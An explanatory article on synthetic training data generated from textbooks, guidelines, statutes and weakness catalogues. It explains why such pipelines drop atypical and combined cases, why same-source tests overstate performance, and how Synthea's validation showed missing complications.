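# Synthetic training data made from reference texts and the loss of atypical cases

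## What is synthetic data made from reference texts, and what is an atypical case?

Synthetic data is training material produced by a program rather than recorded from real events. In medicine, law and software security, developers often start with a *reference text*, a document that describes a category in general terms, such as a textbook entry, a clinical guideline, a statute or a catalogue of software weaknesses. They give the text to a *generator*, which may be a language model, a simulator or a simple template program. The generator turns the description into cases, such as patients who have the disease, disputes that fall under the statute or code that contains the flaw. These cases are *reference-derived synthetic data*, and models trained on them are then used on real patients, disputes and code.

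A description of a category can leave out much of the variation among its members. A textbook entry, for example, describes how a disease usually appears, but the disease appears differently in many patients. Whether a model can recognise these atypical cases depends partly on what its training cases contained, and so on how developers make the training cases.

### From an entry to a trained model

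The developer first chooses an entry. For medicine, it might be the entry on bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain whose classic signs are fever, a stiff neck and an altered mental state. For law, it might be section 433 of the German Civil Code, which requires a seller to hand over the thing sold, free of defects, and transfer ownership of it, and requires the buyer to pay the price and accept delivery. For software, it might be entry 89 of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Entry 89 covers SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query by typing them where the program expects ordinary text.

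The label is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "bacterial meningitis", "the seller must deliver under section 433" or "vulnerable to SQL injection". In ordinary data collection, the case exists first and an expert labels it afterwards. When data is made from reference texts, the label often comes first. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) picks a diagnosis code at random, adds other codes that could plausibly occur with it, and has a language model write a clinical note to fit. Other pipelines let the generator write a question and its answer together, but the reference text still determines which answer is correct.

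The generator then produces examples from the reference text. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), whose prompts are published in full, gave a language model one complete medical guideline at a time and asked for exactly ten multiple-choice questions about realistic patients, based strictly on that guideline. Their 14,192 guidelines came from 16 sources, including the World Health Organization, though about half came from Drugs.com. The prompt behind *LegalMidm* (2026), a Korean legal model, similarly requires questions and answers based solely on the supplied document, with a citation of the relevant provision. For software, a template program can be enough. It contains one flawed piece of code with slots for variable names and surrounding logic, which can be filled in different ways to produce hundreds of variants. The US National Security Agency built its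 Juliet test suite, a large collection of flawed programs sorted by CWE entry, largely this way.

Developers then filter the data, using different criteria. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues filtered for correctness. They had a model try each labelled question eight times and dropped the question if no attempt matched the label, which removed about 8% of the multiple-choice items. Google's developers filtered earlier in the process when they built AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. According to *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), they collected web passages about each disease and had a language model judge whether each was a good description of "common" demographics, symptoms or treatment, a criterion that already favours typical patients. The pipeline in *Autodata* (2026) selects for difficulty. A weak model tries each legal question five times and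 a stronger one three times, and a writing model revises the question for up to 15 rounds to find one that the weak model cannot answer.

The last step is training, which most of these developers do by fine-tuning, meaning they continue training an existing model on the new cases. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six models on a corpus of about 534,000 examples, about 130,000 of them from the guidelines. A newer approach puts the model into simulated encounters and rewards it for good conduct. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model this way on 57,000 generated scenarios, with a second language model playing the patient.

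Developers also need to test a model before release, and the pipeline that made the training data can produce the test with little extra work. A *same-source test* takes its cases from the same reference texts or generator as the training data. The medical coding project generated all of its evaluation data as well as its training data. Most studies of generated clinical conversations and messages also test on held-out synthetic text, according to the survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026). A high score on such a test shows that the model has learned how the generator portrays patients, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model will perform on real patients.

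### Other data that goes by the same name

"Synthetic" also covers material with a different origin, and the origin affects which cases can appear.

Some developers rephrase real records. They have a model reword an actual clinical note, translate it back and forth, or add typing errors. Apartsin and Aperstein point out that this can vary only what the original data already contains. It does preserve atypical cases, since an unusual patient in the original note is still unusual in the reworded one. Developers rephrase reference texts too, but a reworded guideline describes no patients and so contains no cases. The pipeline in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) turned 178 official guidelines into paraphrases and encyclopaedia-style articles, but generated question-and-answer pairs from only 89 of them. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise kept paraphrased Chinese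 legal texts separate from the worked chains of reasoning they generated from textbooks and commentaries.

Others fit a generator to real records. The generator learns statistical patterns from many thousands of patients and produces new records that follow them. Liévin and colleagues list one example, DiagGym, a simulator built on records from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. Such a generator may reproduce unusual patients less distinctly, but the records it learns from include some.

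A model can also learn from its own output. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the journal version of the AMIE paper, describes how AMIE played the patient, the doctor, a moderator and a critic in simulated consultations, and how the developers used the improved dialogues in its next round of training. Repeating such a loop risks *model collapse*, a progressive loss of variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. Generating cases from a textbook once is a different process, but one project can do both, as AMIE did by starting its simulated patients from web descriptions of diseases.

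The line between data made from reference texts and other synthetic data is not sharp. The medical coding project took its labels from a code list but borrowed the layout and writing style of real clinical documents. The *Autodata* pipeline starts from a single legal document and extracts its facts and holdings (what the court decided). If that document is a judgment, it contains the particular facts of a real dispute, which a statute does not. A developer can also supply no document and only name the disease. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of model-written cases for human students and found that most used fairly simple prompts and few drew on outside sources. Without such sources, the model presumably relies on what it remembers from textbooks.

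### Why developers start from a description

Medical developers most readily give privacy as their reason for using synthetic data. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, so a model trained on real clinical notes might reveal something about a patient. The medical coding project generated synthetic notes to avoid that risk. Notes that don't describe a real patient are also far easier to share with other researchers.

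Expert annotation is also slow and expensive, and a pipeline that fixes the label in advance needs much less of it. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had four clinicians rewrite the prompts before the main run, and the model then generated hundreds of thousands of questions.

Licensing is a less obvious motive for generating synthetic data. Many of the guidelines behind *MeditronFO* carry licences that forbid redistribution, so the developers released the generated questions under an open licence and withheld the guidelines. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses German statutes partly because an existing set of real questions came from a web forum and its legal status was debatable.

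Another of the four reasons for using synthetic data is that real examples are scarce. AMIE's developers had transcripts of nearly 99,000 real consultations, an enormous collection by medical standards, but these covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. Each round of simulation added 11,686 dialogues on 5,230 conditions. A generator needs only an entry for each condition, so it can cover thousands of uncommon diseases for which no hospital could find patients on request. This reason is the hardest of the four to dispute, but it can also lead to confusion about the word "rare".

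### Typical, atypical, combined and adversarial cases

A *typical case* closely matches the reference description of its category. An *atypical case* is a real member of the category that lacks expected features or has unexpected ones. In a *combined case*, several categories apply at once, such as two diseases in one patient or several legal provisions in one dispute. An *adversarial input* is one that someone has designed to make the model get it wrong. The table gives an invented example of each for the three entries described earlier.

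| | Bacterial meningitis | Section 433 (sale) | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | A student has a fever, a stiff neck and confusion. | A buyer pays for a used car and the seller refuses to hand it over. | A login page pastes the visitor's text straight into a database query. |
| Atypical | An 80-year-old is drowsy, with no fever and no stiffness in the neck. | A commuter takes a newspaper from an unattended stand and drops coins in a box. Nobody speaks or signs, but it is a sale. | The program stores the visitor's text safely, and another part of it pastes that text into a query weeks later. |
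| Combined | The patient also has rheumatoid arthritis and takes drugs for it that suppress the immune system. | A 16-year-old buys a defective moped without parental consent, so the rules on minors and on defects apply too. | The same page also fails to check whether the visitor has permission to use it. |
| Adversarial | A patient who wants to avoid hospital tells a triage chatbot about a runny nose and denies the headache. | A seller titles the contract "loan" and calls the price a "deposit", so that contract-sorting software misses the sale. | An attacker submits code that calls a function named "sanitize", which does nothing, to get it past an automated reviewer. |

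The medical literature also defines atypical cases largely by reference to the textbook. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, reviewed 56 studies and found no agreed definition. The one they considered most comprehensive refers to "a shortage of prototypical features", including those that textbooks commonly list. They sort features into four groups. Primary features are the ones textbooks always give, such as chest pain in a heart attack. Suggestive features are not classic but still bring the disease to mind, and uncommon features are known but infrequent. Chameleon features are the classic signs of some other disease. The groups help because some atypical cases are harder to diagnose than others. A heart attack whose only sign is fluid on the lungs still points a doctor towards the heart, but a stroke whose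 only sign is a psychiatric disturbance suggests a different disease.

A case is atypical relative to a description, and descriptions change. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2024), in *Definitions and Measurements for Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors*, give the example of COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, doctors regarded loss of taste as an atypical symptom. Later they did not, because the reference text had been updated, while the patients were the same. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), an international consensus document on heart attacks, discourages both "typical" and "atypical", because symptoms called atypical are more common among women under evaluation for a heart attack and the label may delay their diagnosis. That is a fair warning about using the words with patients, but they remain useful for training data, provided they describe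 only how much a case differs from a text.

Adversarial inputs need a similar caution, because a case can be difficult without being hostile. Wendi, a simulated patient in *ResidencyRL*, has swollen lips and suspects an allergy. When the doctor asks about medicines, she mentions "a blood pressure pill" but gives its name only in answer to a direct question. The name matters because some blood pressure drugs cause this kind of swelling. A real patient like her would be reticent without wishing to mislead anyone, unlike the patient in the table who hides a headache to stay out of hospital.

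A rare category is also different from an atypical case. Rabies is very rare in rich countries, but a patient who develops a terror of water weeks after a dog bite is a typical case of it. A heart attack that causes only breathlessness is atypical, even though heart attacks are common. AMIE's training set covered rare diseases generously but had little room for atypical cases of them. Each round contained four dialogues for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 less common ones, and two patients cannot show much of the range within a disease. Atypical, combined and otherwise rare cases form the *tail*. Each is uncommon, but together they make up a sizeable share of real cases.

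### How often the textbook picture is incomplete

Estimates of the share of cases that are atypical vary by disease and by source. Harada and colleagues cite an estimate that up to about 30% of presentations in internal medicine are atypical. Figures for single diseases can be higher.

The best recent numbers on bacterial meningitis come from *Outcomes of adults with community-acquired bacterial meningitis in the Netherlands* (Drost, Schepers and colleagues, 2025), which followed 2,974 adults over 18 years. Fever, neck stiffness and an altered mental state were each present in 71% or 72% of patients, but only 39% had all three. This is close to the 37% expected if the signs were independent (0.72 × 0.72 × 0.71), so the low share does not require an unusual form of the disease. A textbook entry can correctly list signs that most patients have, even though only a minority have all of them.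 The share with all three also varied with the bacterium, from 45% in pneumococcal meningitis to 19% in meningococcal. Because the study included only patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by lumbar puncture, it could not count people whose meningitis nobody suspected, who probably had fewer of the signs.

Patients can show even fewer of the typical signs if they have a second illness or are being treated for one. *Bacterial Meningitis in Patients using Immunosuppressive Medication*, another Dutch study, reported a stiff neck in 60% of episodes among patients taking immunosuppressive drugs, compared with 75% among other patients. All three classic signs were missing in 7 of 87 episodes.

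Atypical heart attacks are harder to count because the total depends on how symptoms are defined. De Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*, examined 3,501 patients in Brazil. About 60% had typical chest pain, defined as pain behind the breastbone or over the heart plus at least one other classic trait, such as a feeling of pressure or spread to the arm or jaw. Another 29% had other chest pain, 5% had upper abdominal pain, and just under 5% had neither chest nor upper abdominal pain. In an older US registry, 43.6% of patients had no chest pain, and de Barros e Silva and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how each registry classified symptoms. *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients*, a single-hospital study of a common form of heart attack, found that roughly 20% of patients reported no chest discomfort.

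The share of cases recorded as atypical also depends on who records them. In the Brazilian data, emergency physicians recorded no chest or upper abdominal pain in 3.2% of heart attacks, while cardiologists who assessed later patients by telemedicine recorded none in 11.0%. Among the emergency physicians' patients, 1.3% of those with typical chest pain died in hospital, compared with 9.0% of those with neither chest nor upper abdominal pain. These death rates are not adjusted for age or other illnesses, so the absence of pain may not explain all of the difference.

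## Why does generating cases from a description lose the unusual ones?

Only 39% of the adults in the Dutch meningitis study had all three classic signs, but a generator that copies the textbook entry gives all three to every patient. Five features of the usual pipeline push generated cases towards the standard picture: gaps in the reference text, working through one entry at a time, the tendency of language models to write likely text, filtering, and choosing the label first. This can happen even when every generated case is correct.

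### Descriptions give vague frequencies or none

Textbook authors use clean examples because they teach better than messy ones. *PsychiatryBench* (2025), a language-model test built from psychiatry textbooks, lists among its own limitations that textbook patients illustrate particular diagnostic principles and may lack the ambiguity and noise of real records. A generator also needs information on how often each sign occurs and which signs occur together, and a list of signs provides neither.

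Suppose a disease has ten features, each present in 80% of patients and independent of the others. A textbook author could reasonably list all ten as characteristic. About 11% of patients (0.8¹⁰) have all ten. The average patient has eight, and about a third lack three or more. A generator that copies the list gives every case all ten features, so it leaves out the other 89% of patients. Real features are often correlated. If the same patients tended to have all the features, the share with the full set could be as high as 80%. A reader cannot tell from the list alone which situation applies.

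Some references do give frequencies, but only in wide bands. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard catalogue of disease features, counts a feature as "frequent" if 30% to 79% of patients have it and "occasional" if 5% to 29% do, according to *Structured Extraction of Real World Medical Knowledge using LLMs* (2024). If ten independent features are all "frequent", the share of patients with all ten could range from about six in a million to 9.5%. The same paper compared the HPO's 48 features of Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, with the records of 38 real patients. Some listed features of the head, neck and limbs were absent from the records, though the doctors may not have written them down.

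Developers know about this problem, but fixing it takes time. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds each synthetic patient from the features listed in Orphanet, a rare-disease database that gives their frequency only in qualitative terms. *Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers* (2025), which simulated test patients from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), acknowledges that each symptom should have its own probability. Matching the HPO's terms to the symptom checker's already took about two hours per disease, and setting those probabilities would have more than doubled the work.

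*SynGP500* (2025), a set of synthetic Australian general practice notes, uses epidemiological data to keep rare conditions from appearing too often. Statistics on how common a disease is can determine how many of the patients should have diabetes, but not how many of those should lack the usual symptoms.

### Combinations never arise when entries are used one at a time

A reference work has one entry per category, and the simplest generator uses one entry at a time. For example, *CLiVR* (2025), a virtual reality system that trains medical students rather than models, picks one syndrome at random at the start of each simulation and puts its symptoms into the language model's prompt.

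A list of 100 conditions has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. Generating cases one condition at a time can cover all 100 conditions and still include none of these combinations. AMIE's list of 5,230 conditions has about 13.7 million pairs. Most of them are too rare to matter, but a developer would need some source other than the entries to know which ones matter.

This looks like the easiest of the five causes to fix, since the medical coding project described earlier already adds plausible extra codes to each note. But joining two lists of features often doesn't produce an accurate combined case, because the features can interact. Immunosuppressive drugs made a stiff neck less common among the Dutch meningitis patients, and a generator could miss this even if it had the entries on both meningitis and arthritis. Legal provisions interact too. When a 16-year-old buys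 a defective moped, the rules on minors determine whether there is a valid contract, and therefore whether the buyer has any contractual rights over the defect.

### Language models mostly write likely text

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then drawing one. Developers often adjust the draw to avoid nonsense, either by lowering the "temperature", which makes likely tokens even likelier, or by discarding all but the most probable candidates. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that both adjustments thin out or cut off the tail (the rarest part) of the model's output. Some loss occurs even without them, because a model cannot learn about things too rare to appear in its training sample.

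*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measured this using an artificial language whose variety was known. The experimenters trained 10,000 small models on samples of different sizes from the language. Most models produced less variety than the language contained, but those trained on the smallest samples produced more.

Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers tune a base model to give helpful answers, partly by using human ratings. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters contribute to low variety because people prefer familiar text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, in which raters had scored both answers in each pair as equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer, meaning the one a base model gave a higher probability, more helpful. The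 estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no preference.

A short formula shows how such a preference reduces variety. Let α be the weight on typicality, and let β measure how strongly the tuning keeps the model close to the base model. Among equally good answers, the tuned model's probability for each one is proportional to the base model's probability raised to the power

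γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours whatever was already common. Suppose a base model would write a typical patient 70% of the time and an atypical one 30% of the time. With γ = 2 the split becomes 84% to 16%, and with γ = 4 it becomes 97% to 3%. These values of γ are illustrative. The estimates of α come from average probabilities per token, so they cannot be used directly in the formula to predict the split for a whole case.

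Tuning a model on preferences may exaggerate the majority preference even when raters are unbiased. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves that a common tuning method can do this, in some cases to 100% against 0%, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

Variety can also disappear before preference tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages. On 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The version trained to reason step by step ended with 38% of the base model's variety. Most of the loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The general-purpose version, which learned from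 a broader mix of sources, ended with 34% but lost more of its variety during preference tuning. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites the opposite result, that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and preference tuning removes it. The Olmo comparison suggests that the outcome depends on how varied the training answers are, which may explain the disagreement.

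Part of this loss is welcome, because post-training also removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test. They also found that the range of vocabulary stayed level or grew while the range of meaning shrank. A thousand generated patients could therefore have different names, jobs and turns of phrase but otherwise be very similar.

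Using several generators may add less variety than a developer hopes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended questions. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had its own style. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study overstated the similarity. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed its similarity threshold, although the original pairs passed two to three times as often. In their own test, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors for time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The rest formed a long tail, much of it from five models that offered several metaphors at once.

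Repeating a request does not reliably produce the unusual cases. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked a model for five exam questions, cleared the conversation and repeated the request 200 times. About 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The figure was about 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. The exam questions covered introductory biology and computer science, so a standard syllabus might explain the difference, but comparing two kinds of request can't establish that. Better prompts, such as ones that ask for several answers with their probabilities, recover some of the lost variety.

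Apartsin and Aperstein point out that rare conditions have the fewest examples in the generator's training data, and that the generator is most likely to stereotype them or leave out details.

### Filters that check against the source remove exceptions

Developers have good reason to filter generated clinical text. Apartsin and Aperstein warn that its errors often read smoothly and can corrupt the labels without anyone noticing. But a strict check against the reference text also removes realistic cases that are unusual. If the entry for meningitis lists fever, the check rejects an elderly patient with no fever, whether the generator made a mistake or portrayed a real kind of patient.

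A filter that relies on a model's answers has a similar effect. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues discarded a question if none of a model's eight attempts matched the label. If the attempts are independent, a question that the model gets right 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, chance of being kept. For a question it gets right only 1% of the time, the chance is 8%. The filter therefore mainly removes questions that the model almost always gets wrong. Some of these have wrong labels and should be removed, but others may describe atypical patients whom the model consistently misdiagnoses, and a model has the most to learn from those cases.

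Using the same model to write and check cases is another weakness. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) describes a pipeline for psychiatric cases in which one language model did both. When that model was Qwen, every case passed at the first attempt with no violations, which the paper treats as a warning sign of "fluent self-approval". A checker that shares the writer's picture of a disorder is unlikely to flag the patients as too typical.

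Not every filter works in this direction. The legal pipeline in *Autodata* keeps questions that a weak model fails, which favours hard cases, though hard cases are not necessarily realistic.

### The label comes before the case

On the first day of illness, a doctor may be unable to tell whether a patient with a fever and a headache has influenza or early meningitis, because the available facts support either diagnosis. A pipeline that starts from the label "bacterial meningitis" and asks for a matching patient produces a case with a known answer, and the prompt encourages the generator to include some detail that points to it. The right answer is never "it is too early to tell" unless the developer makes that one of the labels.

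Choosing the label first would do no harm if the generator had accurate frequencies. It could draw diseases as often as they occur, then draw each patient's symptoms as often as they occur in that disease, so the same symptoms would appear under several labels in the right proportions. Suppose 20% of meningitis patients and 50% of influenza patients have a fever and a headache but no stiff neck, and influenza is 1,000 times as common. About one in 2,500 patients with those symptoms then has meningitis. In a training set with equal numbers of both diseases, two in seven do, so a model trained on it would greatly overestimate the probability of meningitis in these patients. If the meningitis patients in the training set were all textbook cases with stiff necks, the model would learn nothing about meningitis patients without them.

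Experts sometimes disagree about the categories themselves. Theories of mental disorder, for example, are contested, and *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* acknowledges that generating cases from a single theory copies that theory's assumptions and gaps into every case.

In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) tested whether several open models would produce ambiguous examples when asked, using four language tasks. They counted an example as ambiguous if a classifier's confidence in the correct label fluctuated a lot during training. Prompting for ambiguous examples had no consistent effect. On the two classification tasks, sentiment and emotion, most of the synthetic sets were easier to learn than the human-written ones. In grammatical parsing, the synthetic sets tended to be harder to learn, probably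 because the models generated poor parses.

Easier examples did not produce better classifiers. When Lago and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers on human-written reviews, the one trained on human-written data was right 58.1% of the time, and those trained on full synthetic sets were right between 38.3% and 43.0% of the time. The models that generated those sets were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better, and the examples were not drawn from reference texts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a clear instruction will produce the missing cases.

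### Why more samples cannot restore what is missing

All five causes have the same statistical effect. Let R be the distribution of real cases in a category, T the distribution of its typical cases and U the distribution of its atypical ones. If a is the share of real cases that are atypical, then

R = (1 − a)T + aU.

The generator produces a different mixture,

G = (1 − b)T + bU,

where b is smaller than a and may be zero. Among n generated cases, the expected number of atypical ones is bn. If b is zero, this number is zero whether the developer generates a thousand cases or a million. A larger sample gives a more accurate picture of G, but G is the wrong distribution.

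A model trained on G can still recognise some atypical cases, because they resemble typical ones or because its original training included similar ones. Suppose 30% of real cases are atypical and the model catches 40% of them. Training on more typical examples might raise its recall on typical cases (the share it catches) to 100%. Its overall recall would then be 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 40% = 82%, and adding more typical examples would not raise it further unless they also improved recall on atypical cases.

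Dohmatob and colleagues proved a more general version, in which there are many kinds of case and some are much rarer than others. They ranked the kinds by frequency and gave the kind at rank i a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1 (this β has nothing to do with the one in the tuning formula). The generator produces only the k most common kinds. A learner that memorises every kind it sees trains on n generated samples, and its error on real data is then roughly proportional to

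n^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)).

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second does not depend on n. With β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, the second term is about 0.01, and improvement stops at around a million samples. The learner is far simpler than a language model, but experiments with Llama 2 and with a small model trained on arithmetic supported the prediction.

The same theory predicts that the error eventually starts to fall again if a fixed share of the training set is real, however small. The number of samples needed for this is inversely proportional to the share, so a set with 1% real data needs about ten times as many as one with 10%. This result assumes that each kind of case has one definite answer, and the recovery is less pronounced when answers are uncertain.

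### Why a same-source test hides the loss

A test made by the same generator contains the same mixture G, so it barely examines the cases that the training data lacked. Suppose again that 30% of real cases are atypical, and that a model catches 95% of typical cases and 40% of atypical ones. If 2% of the cases in the same-source test are atypical, the results are:

| | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
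| Real cases | 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 40% | 78.5% |
| Same-source test | 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% | 93.9% |

The test overstates recall by 15.4 percentage points. In general, the overstatement is the difference between the two atypical shares (here 0.28) multiplied by the difference between the two recall rates (here 55 points). It disappears only if the test has the right share of atypical cases or the model has the same recall on both kinds of case.

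Such a test also measures progress poorly. If the developer doubled the model's recall on atypical cases to 80%, its recall on real cases would rise by 12 points, to 90.5%. The same-source score would rise by less than one point, to 94.7%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. The test can even give the worse of two models a higher score. A model that catches 97% of typical cases but only 20% of atypical ones would score 95.5% on the same-source test, higher than either version of the first model, but would catch only 73.9% of real cases.

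Generating a larger test set does not help, for the same reason that a larger training set does not. Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that held-out synthetic text cannot detect this kind of failure. They call training on synthetic data and testing on real data the field's most trustworthy yardstick.

### How this differs from model collapse

Researchers often discuss the loss of unusual cases under the name of model collapse, which requires repeated rounds of training on generated data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the idea famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). In a 2023 preprint, they had distinguished two stages. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tail of the original distribution, and in late collapse it blurs distinct parts of that distribution together until the result bears little resemblance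 to the original.

The simplest demonstration uses a bell curve. A program estimates the mean and spread of some real data, draws new data from the estimated curve, and repeats the process on the new data alone. Each round works from a finite sample and loses a little of the extremes, which later rounds cannot recover. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that with n samples per round, the spread shrinks to nothing after roughly n rounds. In a model of word frequencies, rare words disappear first, because the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

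Later work showed that the outcome depends heavily on discarding the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. The error on test stories kept rising when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, keeping the old data holds the error below a fixed limit however many rounds follow.

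Rare cases can disappear even when the average stays stable. In the same study, models that generated pictures of faces kept the main differences between people, such as gender, even after several rounds with accumulated data. But they seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

Other researchers report that collapse can occur even when real data remains in the mix. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that it persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. Some of this disagreement is about how to define collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some papers count any increase in error, while others count only error that grows without limit. In one experiment, a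 face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, which one team called collapse and another did not. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic, but they regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives the most precise condition so far for avoiding collapse. It returns to the bell curve, but each round adds a mixture of real and generated data, with no labels to show which is which. The estimates converge to the true values if every round includes some fixed share of real data, however small, or even if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. The estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate as long as less than half of each batch is generated. Beyond that, it improves more slowly, and the rate becomes arbitrarily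 slow as the generated share approaches 100%.

These experiments and proofs start with original data that contains the tail and examine how to avoid losing it. A pipeline that starts from a reference text may lack most of the tail in its first round, before any repetition. Keeping every generated case does not help, because it cannot add cases that were missing from the start. Adding real cases does help, but many are needed. If 10% of a training set is real and 30% of those real cases are atypical, real atypical cases make up only 3% of the whole set.

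## What do synthetic medical cases leave out?

Synthea, an open-source program from MITRE, generates simulated patients from clinical guidelines, published research and public statistics. According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, it models patients' lives and medical histories without using any individual's data. Anything unusual about a Synthea patient must therefore come from the references or from the people who turned them into code, so the program is a good test of what such sources leave out.

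### How Synthea builds a patient

Synthea starts with a synthetic population that matches local census figures for age, race, income and education, then runs each resident through a set of disease modules. Each module is a flowchart in which some steps are medical events, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, and others determine which step comes next.

The developers' simplified example covers ear infections in children. The chance of an infection depends on the child's age. An infection leads to a doctor's visit, where a random draw determines whether the child gets an antibiotic or a painkiller. Most modules then simulate outcomes such as recovery, with probabilities from published studies or clinical experts.

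The random draws produce variety only along branches that somebody has put in the flowchart. If the module for an operation has no branch for an infected wound, no patient develops a wound infection, however many patients the program simulates.

### The 2019 validation

In *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) checked Synthea against quality measures, the statistics that health systems use to find poor care. These measures count how often care departs from what guidelines recommend. The team compared a ready-made population of 1,193,439 synthetic Massachusetts residents with published figures for real patients in the state.

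| Measure | Synthetic residents | Real Massachusetts patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0 of 207 (0%) | 2.9% |
| Death within 30 days of admission for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 3 of 409 (0.7%) | 7.0% |
| High blood pressure brought under control | 0 of 241,311 (0%) | 74.5% |

They also measured screening for colorectal cancer, but the paper gives two different rates for it, so that result is best left aside.

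Two of the synthetic groups are small, but luck is unlikely to explain why no complications appear among the 207 joint replacement patients. At the real complication rate, about six of them would have had one, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.2%. A better explanation is that the measure counts eight complications, and Synthea used a diagnosis code for only one of them, pneumonia. Chen and colleagues tried related codes and looser time limits and still found no cases.

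At the real death rate, about 29 of the 409 COPD admissions would have ended in death within a month, instead of three. When the team counted all admissions of patients with COPD, whatever the reason, the death rate rose to about 5% (the paper gives both 4.7% and 5.7%). That is closer to the real figure, but it includes people admitted for other reasons, so it does not show that Synthea portrays severe flare-ups correctly. Synthea also used two diagnosis codes for the disease, while the official measure uses 20.

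Chen and colleagues conclude that Synthea does not model departures from standard care or their consequences. This explains the missing complications, but not why no synthetic patient had high blood pressure under control, since the care that guidelines recommend would have controlled it in many of them. Once a synthetic resident developed high blood pressure, it apparently stayed high permanently. The team suspects that obesity worked the same way, since 62.6% of synthetic adults were obese, compared with 23.3% of real ones. Synthea makes outcomes too uniform, with all patients recovering from knee replacements and none from high blood pressure. Real patients' outcomes vary in both cases.

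The real figures come mostly from insurance claims rather than medical records, and each disease had only one measure. Differences in record-keeping could explain a gap of a few percentage points, but hardly a fall from 74.5% to zero.

### What has changed in Synthea since

Synthea had 38 modules at the time of the validation and now has more than 90, according to its project page. Some of the new ones came from a US government project on synthetic health data. The factsheet from ONC (2022), the federal office for health information technology, lists modules for cerebral palsy, spina bifida and acute myeloid leukaemia, along with a standard method for building others. The cerebral palsy module covers uncontrolled drooling, which the factsheet says affects about 40% of children with the condition. A published percentage like this lets a module give a symptom to only some patients.

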